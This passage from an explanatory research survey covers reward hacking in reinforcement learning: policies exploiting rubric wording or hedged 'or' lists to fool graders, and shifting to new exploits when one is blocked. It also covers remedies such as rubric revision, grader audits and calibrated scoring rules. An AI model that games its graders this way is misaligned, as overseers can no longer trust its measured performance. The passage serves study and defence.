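Developers can also change the rules during training when an exploit appears. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for open-ended tasks graded with rubrics. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a good response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's response meets a criterion only by exploiting its wording, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. A response that breaks one of these new rules gets a reward of 0, whatever its other scores.

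In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy wrote a Python program. The judge compared the program with the anchor and added a rule requiring a broadcast script. If a policy learned to answer "1812 or 1811", the same process could add a rule that the response must settle on one year.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps and measured how often another model preferred its responses to the anchors. With fixed rubrics, this rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general rules against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. With the full *CARE* method, the rate was still rising near the end of training and reached 47%. Part of that gain came from a second process, which made the rubrics more demanding when the judge found no exploit.

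The judge's decisions matter more than the act of revising rubrics. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of those decisions when the judge had an anchor and 67.1% when it didn't. Compared with leaving them alone, revising rubrics without anchors lowered the score on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, from 81.2 to 77.4.

The zero reward also worked better than an ordinary deduction, which let responses make up for a violation by scoring well elsewhere. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a zero reward makes a badly written rule more harmful. If the new rule were "the response must mention only one year", an honest answer of "1812, though some sources give 1811" would score 0.

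Blocking one exploit can lead a policy to learn another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs in which a policy had learned to fool the grader, but added a program that rejected one kind of exploit. In all four, the policy learned a different exploit. A rule against lists could similarly lead a policy toward vague answers or persuasive formatting, so developers need to watch for other exploits too.

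### An audit for lists

Three measurements would show whether a grader rewards lists and whether a policy is learning to write them.

To track the number of candidates per answer, a separate program or language model extracts every candidate from a sample of responses at regular points in training, without access to the reference. It should also record whether each response settles on one candidate, so that "1812, though possibly 1811" and "1812 or 1811" are counted separately. Answer length is a poor substitute for counting candidates. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, explanations became shorter while citing more features.

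Before training starts, the developer can test the grader with planted lists, which are written for questions with known answers. Half should contain the reference answer and a plausible wrong answer, and half should contain only wrong answers. The first half shows how often the grader accepts lists that include the correct answer. The developer can compare this rate with the 57% threshold for a model as unsure as the one in the Citibank example. The second half shows how often the grader accepts a list simply because it is a list. Correct and incorrect single answers provide a baseline.

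These tests should vary the order of the candidates and the wording, including "or", "and", commas and a stated preference. Lyu and colleagues found that a grader's acceptance rate for one particular string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average rate for that kind of exploit. Each version also needs a reasonable sample. A measured acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with 400 lists and about 14 with 50.

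A developer can test whether a grader rewards lists by cutting each response to one candidate and grading it again. The cut version keeps the candidate the response prefers, or the first one if it states no preference. Under containment match, cutting "1812 or 1811" to "1812" lowers the expected score from 0.7 to 0.4, so listing 1811 had added 0.3. If a commitment rule is working, cutting should never lower the score. Responses that correct themselves need care, because keeping the first year in "1811, no, 1812" would discard the answer the model chose.

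Acceptance rates alone don't predict which exploit a policy will learn, because the policy has to produce the exploit before the grader can accept it. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number generated in one training run, to estimate how often their starting policies produced each exploit. In their main runs, an exploit took hold only if the grader would initially have accepted at least 1.92 examples of it per step of 256 responses.

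If that figure applied to lists, and a grader accepted one in ten lists that included the answer, two-year lists would have to make up about 11% of responses to the Citibank question to reach it. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one small model and from exploits that contained no answer. Lists also have to earn more reward than the single answers they compete with.

One audit before training isn't enough, either. In three of six runs with two planted exploits, the model learned one exploit first and later switched to the other, which the grader accepted more often. Repeating the audit at checkpoints would catch such a switch.

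### What readers lose when doubt disappears

The main objection to these remedies is that expressing doubt can help the reader. Someone who reads "1812 or 1811" knows to check the answer and which two years to check. A confident "1812" gives them no warning, even though it is wrong six times in ten.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well ordinary hedges indicate that an answer is wrong. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. Two of the researchers coded whether each answer was correct and whether it contained wording such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%.

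Hedging was a real but weak sign of error. About 17% of answers contained a hedge, and a reader who checked only those would catch about 25% of the errors. A randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less certain than a randomly chosen right one only 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

Hedges also didn't reliably indicate when a model was guessing. When the question lacked a key detail, 27.3% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. The study coded words of doubt rather than lists, so it doesn't show how often a second candidate is right.

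Better prompts can make a model's wording more informative. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compares how decisive a statement sounds with how consistently the model repeats it when asked again. The statement's score is 1 minus the gap between the two. If the imagined model names 1812 in 40% of its answers, an unhedged "1812" scores 0.4, while wording that people read as 40% certain scores 1.

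In tests of 16 models on ten datasets, the models' wording generally matched their own confidence poorly, and simply asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that led models to reflect on their confidence improved the scores by up to 61%. A model's confidence can be wrong, but wording that matches it gives readers information that training with a grader that penalizes hedging would remove.

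A weak signal today is a reason to avoid giving a hedge credit just because one of its candidates matches the reference answer, and to find a reward that makes expressed doubt more accurate, but it isn't a good reason to penalize all hedges.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A model can express doubt without choosing between a single answer and a list if it states a probability for each candidate. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score in a closely related form, rewards it for stating those probabilities honestly. If the model gives candidate i a stated probability of qᵢ, and the correct candidate has a stated probability of q*, the score is

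$$S = 2q^* - \sum_i q_i^2$$

The first term rewards probability placed on the right answer. The second charges for the probabilities stated, and charges more when they are concentrated on one answer. If the model's real probabilities are pᵢ, its expected score is

$$E[S] = \sum_i p_i^2 - \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The model can't change the first sum by misreporting. The second sum is zero only when every stated probability equals the real one, so the honest report has the highest expected score. The table applies this to the Citibank question, with the remaining 0.1 assigned to one other year.

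| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.4 on 1812, 0.3 on 1811, 0.2 on 1813, 0.1 on the other year | 0.30 |
| One third on each of the three named years | 0.27 |
| Half each on 1812 and 1811 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 on each of twenty years, including all four candidates | 0.05 |
| No probabilities | 0 |
| Certainty in 1812 | −0.20 |

This rule allows lists but doesn't automatically reward them. A list that gives its candidates equal weight scores slightly lower than one with honest weights, a very wide range earns almost nothing, and claiming false certainty scores lower than giving no answer. A model that knows the answer can still earn a full 1 by stating it with certainty.

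The same idea works with one answer and one confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is p². On the Citibank question, that is 0.16 for 1812 and 0.09 for 1811, so the model does best by answering 1812 with 40% confidence. Claiming certainty in 1812 again gives an expected reward of −0.20. The paper proves that rewards of this kind favor answers that are both accurate and calibrated, meaning that answers given with 40% confidence are right 40% of the time.

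The reward for correctness is necessary because a model rewarded only for calibration could name an absurd year, state zero confidence in it, and be perfectly calibrated.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a reward that resembles a bet. As *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, a confident answer earns a lot if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong, so the best policy is to report calibrated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* prompts the model for every possible answer it knows, with a confidence from 0 to 10 for each. The prompt also forbids putting several answers in one block and requires a specific year for questions about dates. These instructions rule out "1812 or 1811" and "the early nineteenth century" as single entries, but the model can still express the same doubt by listing years separately with a confidence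 for each.

### Training models to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three distinct answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Because the number of answers is fixed, the policy can't raise its reward by adding a fourth. For questions with one correct answer, a format rule encourages confidences that add up to no more than 1.

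The researchers tested three kinds of task. In the medical task, several diagnoses could fit the patient's symptoms. The trivia questions came from HotpotQA and had one correct answer, but they had removed some of the passages needed to find it. In the coding task, different programs could solve the same problem. The table compares this training with training the model to give one answer and its confidence in it. They tested the single-answer model both by sampling it three times and asking it for three answers at once.

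| Task | Training and test | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single answer, three samples | 0.65 | 55% |
| Diagnosis | Single answer, asked for three | 0.49 | 32% |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% |
| Trivia | Single answer, three samples | 0.22 | 17% |
| Trivia | Single answer, asked for three | 0.23 | 17% |
| Trivia | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% |
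| Coding | Single answer, three samples | 0.89 | 27% |
| Coding | Single answer, asked for three | 0.92 | 35% |
| Coding | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% |

Models trained to give three answers found more correct ones on every task. Asking a model trained for one answer to give three worked less well, especially for diagnoses. The model trained for three used 510 tokens to give three diagnoses, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses.

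The chosen answer was the first in the list, or a random one of the three samples. On trivia, the task most like the Citibank question, giving three answers didn't make the first one less accurate. On diagnoses, accuracy fell from 55% to 43%. A developer who needs one dependable answer might therefore prefer the single-answer model, while a doctor looking for possibilities to investigate might prefer the list.

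Calibration also depended on the task. For diagnoses, the average gap between confidence in the chosen answer and its accuracy was small, at 2 percentage points with training to give one answer and 1 point with training to give three. With three-answer training instead of one-answer training, the gap on coding fell from 53 points to 37, which is still large, and the gap on trivia rose from 13 to 31.

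Puri and colleagues attribute the trivia result to the model's habit of making its confidences add up to 1. The correct answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time, so an honest total would usually have been much lower. The format rule allowed lower totals and the reward favored them, but the model kept the habit after training.

On a question like the Citibank one, the incentive for accurate confidences is also small. Honestly reporting 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three named years has an expected reward of 0.697, compared with 0.689 for giving each a third. The reward depends far more on whether the list includes the right year than on how the model divides its confidence. Giving the confidence term more weight would widen the gap between the two reports, but Puri and colleagues don't test this. They suggest better exploration, so that the policy tries confidences with lower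 totals often enough during training to learn that they get a higher reward.
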